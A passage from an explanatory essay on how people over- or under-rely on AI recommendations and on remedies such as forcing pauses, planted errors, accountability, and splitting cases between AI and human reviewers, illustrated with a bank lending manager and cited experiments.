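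The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images finished gives about 15.4 right answers in five minutes with the bonus and 16.3 without any bonus, so an employer who cares about output would have paid extra for slightly fewer right answers.

### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Doctors used these steps before anyone applied them to AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or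 click a button before seeing the suggestion.

The three forcing steps worked about equally well. When the AI was wrong, they cut the share of people who followed it from 64 to 48 per cent. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The bottom row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
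| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Accuracy rose by 19 points when the AI was wrong but hardly changed overall, so people must have done worse when it was right. The forcing steps reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. If the AI had been wrong less than about a fifth of the time, the same gain and loss would have lowered overall accuracy.

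People also rated the forcing steps as more complex than immediate advice, and they tended to like a system less if it was one where they did well when the AI was wrong. A 30-second wait on each of sixty files would add half an hour to the lending manager's day. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing helps people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. This was true for choosing the best replacement, but both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient to remove.

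Newer tests suggest that it matters what an interruption asks people to do. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Asking people to identify the assumptions behind the plan reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental load. Asking how the result would change if a step were different worked less well, but people found that question more helpful, so an employer who surveyed staff to choose between the two would probably pick the less effective one. Asking both may have been no better, or even worse.

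Forcing can also fail with more serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. If checking is still hard after a forced pause, people may wait and then accept the advice without checking it.

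### Planted errors

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who miss one find out immediately, and supervisors see how many each screener catches. The practice is meant to counter people's tendency to miss things they rarely find. In a laboratory search task, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

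Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among an AI's answers, which applies the same idea to office work. If the lending program gets one file in 600 wrong, the manager, who reviews sixty files a day, sees an error about once every ten working days. If the bank adds three planted errors a day, she sees one about every 20 files, and the bank can measure how many of the planted ones she catches.

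But people who expect more targets also raise more false alarms. If the planted errors lead her to override one more right answer in every hundred, she will introduce about six errors for each real one the program makes. At an airport, a false alarm leads to a bag search that takes a few minutes. The bank would need a similar second step, such as sending her overrides to a colleague before acting on them. It would also have to catch any planted errors she missed before they reached applicants, and some managers would resent the tests. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used planted errors to measure how alert people were, but did not test whether planting errors regularly keeps them alert.

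### Answering for accuracy

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick followed up their flight simulation study by making participants accountable for different aspects of their work. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. But in a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making the pilots accountable had no clear effect, although those who already felt accountable checked the automation more carefully.

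Holding people accountable for how often they follow an AI can increase under-reliance. The freelancers in Almog's study followed the AI less, and became less accurate, when an evaluator could see how often they had switched to its answer. A bank should therefore judge its managers on how their decisions turn out, not on how often they override the program. This is difficult with loans, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could ask a second manager to examine a random sample of refusals in full, though this would take up that manager's time.

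### Giving people only the cases where they help

All these remedies are meant to change how a person handles the cases the AI sends her. An employer can instead choose which cases to send. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026) presents a method for this. It is by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, two of whom also worked on the radiology study.

Their method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a probability *x* that the statement is true. These probabilities must be calibrated, so that 80 per cent of the statements rated at 80 per cent are true. The researchers show people the probabilities and record *V*(*x*), the share of answers people get right at each *x*. An employer who followed the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The employer should therefore automate a case when that number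 is higher than *V*(*x*), and otherwise leave it to a person.

They call *V* a sufficient statistic because it is all the designer needs to know about people's behaviour. It includes any loss from laziness, distrust or overconfidence, so the designer can choose a design without working out the cause. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words it or how it handles other cases.

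In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, after seeing GPT-4o's probability for each one. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance to win $20. When the AI put the probability at 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, so their judgement improved on the AI's. When it put the probability below 33 or above 69 per cent, they did worse than if they had followed the AI. The best design therefore automates those cases and gives people the rest, along with the AI's probability.

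A second stage tested this design and four others on new participants. The times are averages over all statements, including automated ones, which count as zero.

| Design | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The same, but the AI gives only one of three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
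| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest seeing its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 points of these results. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than either the AI alone or people with the AI, and took less than half of people's time. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they kept made no measurable difference, so the gain came almost entirely from dividing the work. This fits the radiology study's conclusion that few cases should go to a person who sees the AI's prediction.

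Agarwal and colleagues then asked why people did worse than the AI on clear cases. They measured effort by how long people took, whether they clicked a search link and whether they reported using other sources. They used the group without AI to estimate how accurate people's own information was at each level of effort. From this, they worked out what people with the AI probably knew for themselves, and compared their actual answers with the ones they would have given had they combined this knowledge correctly with the AI's probability.

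People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was completely uncertain, but this reduced effort mattered little. Seeing the AI's probabilities made people's own information only about 0.1 points less accurate on average, though 2.7 points less accurate on statements the AI rated as probably false. The larger problem was that people overrated what they had found out for themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Correcting the weight they gave their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 points for correcting the weight they gave the AI's probability.

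Praising the AI to people like these would achieve little, and showing them their own mistakes might achieve more. The radiologists had the opposite problem, since they gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. This part of the analysis was unplanned, and it misses any loss of attention that doesn't affect time or searching, like the one Cymek and colleagues suspected in their circuit-board inspectors.

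### Advice for people who follow only some of it

If a person has to decide every case, the AI can at least adjust its recommendations for how often she will ignore them. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows that the plan that works best when people always follow it can do worse than no advice when they follow it only some of the time.

Suppose a borrower has fallen behind. The manager's usual approach recovers €5,000. The program recommends pausing repayments and then agreeing a new schedule, which would recover €5,500. But if she grants the pause and then returns to her usual approach, which doesn't suit a borrower who has stopped paying, the bank recovers only €1,000. If she follows each recommendation with probability *q*, the bank recovers on average

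5,000 − 4,000*q* + 4,500*q*²

At *q* = 0.7 that is €4,405, so the better plan loses the bank €595. The plan beats her usual approach only if she follows more than 89 per cent of the recommendations. A program that took *q* = 0.7 into account would advise her to carry on as usual. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example, the threshold is 95 per cent. They also prove that the loss from ignoring partial compliance can be arbitrarily large.

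At Alibaba's warehouses, a program told workers which box to use for each order. The company changed the recommendation for orders where workers were likely to overrule it. Overrides fell by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent. The workers had often been right, because they could fold or squash items that the program treated as rigid. Adapting to the workers therefore improved the advice and made them more willing to follow it.

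This remedy limits the damage from under-reliance without making anyone more attentive. It also treats people as complying at a fixed rate, although they may follow good advice and ignore bad advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mention a car parts retailer where merchants overrode 71 per cent of a program's recommendations, which lowered profitability by 5.8 per cent on average. But overrides raised profitability for products with growing sales, where the program had little history to learn from. The retailer might do better to let merchants decide on new products and automate decisions on old ones than to adjust every recommendation to an average rate of compliance.

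### A worse AI, or no person?

In theory, an employer might deliberately choose an unreliable AI so that people keep working. Aouad and colleagues describe another model, in which an employer may prefer a less reliable tool because a more reliable one is harder and more expensive to monitor. In practice, removing the person from the decision may gain much more. Giving Dell'Acqua's recruiters the weaker AI may have gained about one percentage point, while letting the better AI decide alone would have gained about ten.

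A more general objection to buying a worse AI is that an employer can hide a good AI's answer in some cases, or make it vaguer, so that people get no more information than a worse AI would give them. The good AI can still decide the clear cases. A worse AI is therefore worth choosing only if it is cheaper, or if people would make less effort just because they knew the better system was there.

Hiding information helps only if people's effort falls steeply enough as the AI becomes more certain. Suppose the AI rates one statement 30 per cent likely to be true and another 90 per cent. Telling people "60 per cent" for both would help only if they judged statements more accurately at 60 than they do on average at 30 and 90. In the fact-checking experiment they did not, because the better information more than made up for the drop in effort when the AI was more certain.

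Agarwal and colleagues also used *V* to predict what would happen with a newer AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a sample of 5,000 statements:

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything with it | Best division of cases | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

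These are calculations, not new experiments, and they assume that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. If that is right, a better AI would make people more accurate, so the employer would have no reason to hold it back. But leaving every decision to people would go from raising accuracy slightly to lowering it by more than three points. Even the best division of decisions between people and Sol would barely improve on Sol alone, because people do only slightly better than the AI on most of the statements left to them.

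A worse AI could still make sense if a person had to decide every case, her effort collapsed whenever the AI seemed reliable, and the employer couldn't withhold the AI's answer. The law might require a person to decide, but the employer would need evidence from the particular job that effort collapses. Most software can easily be set up to withhold the AI's answer, so the last condition would rarely hold.

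Removing people carries a risk that an average like *V* can hide. The program that refused the nurse's loan may have been very confident that she was the tenant who had defaulted. If managers usually do worse than the program when it is confident in a refusal, the best design would automate her refusal, even though the letter in her file would have changed the decision. The bank could reduce this risk by sending the manager every file that contains a document the program hasn't used, however confident the program is.
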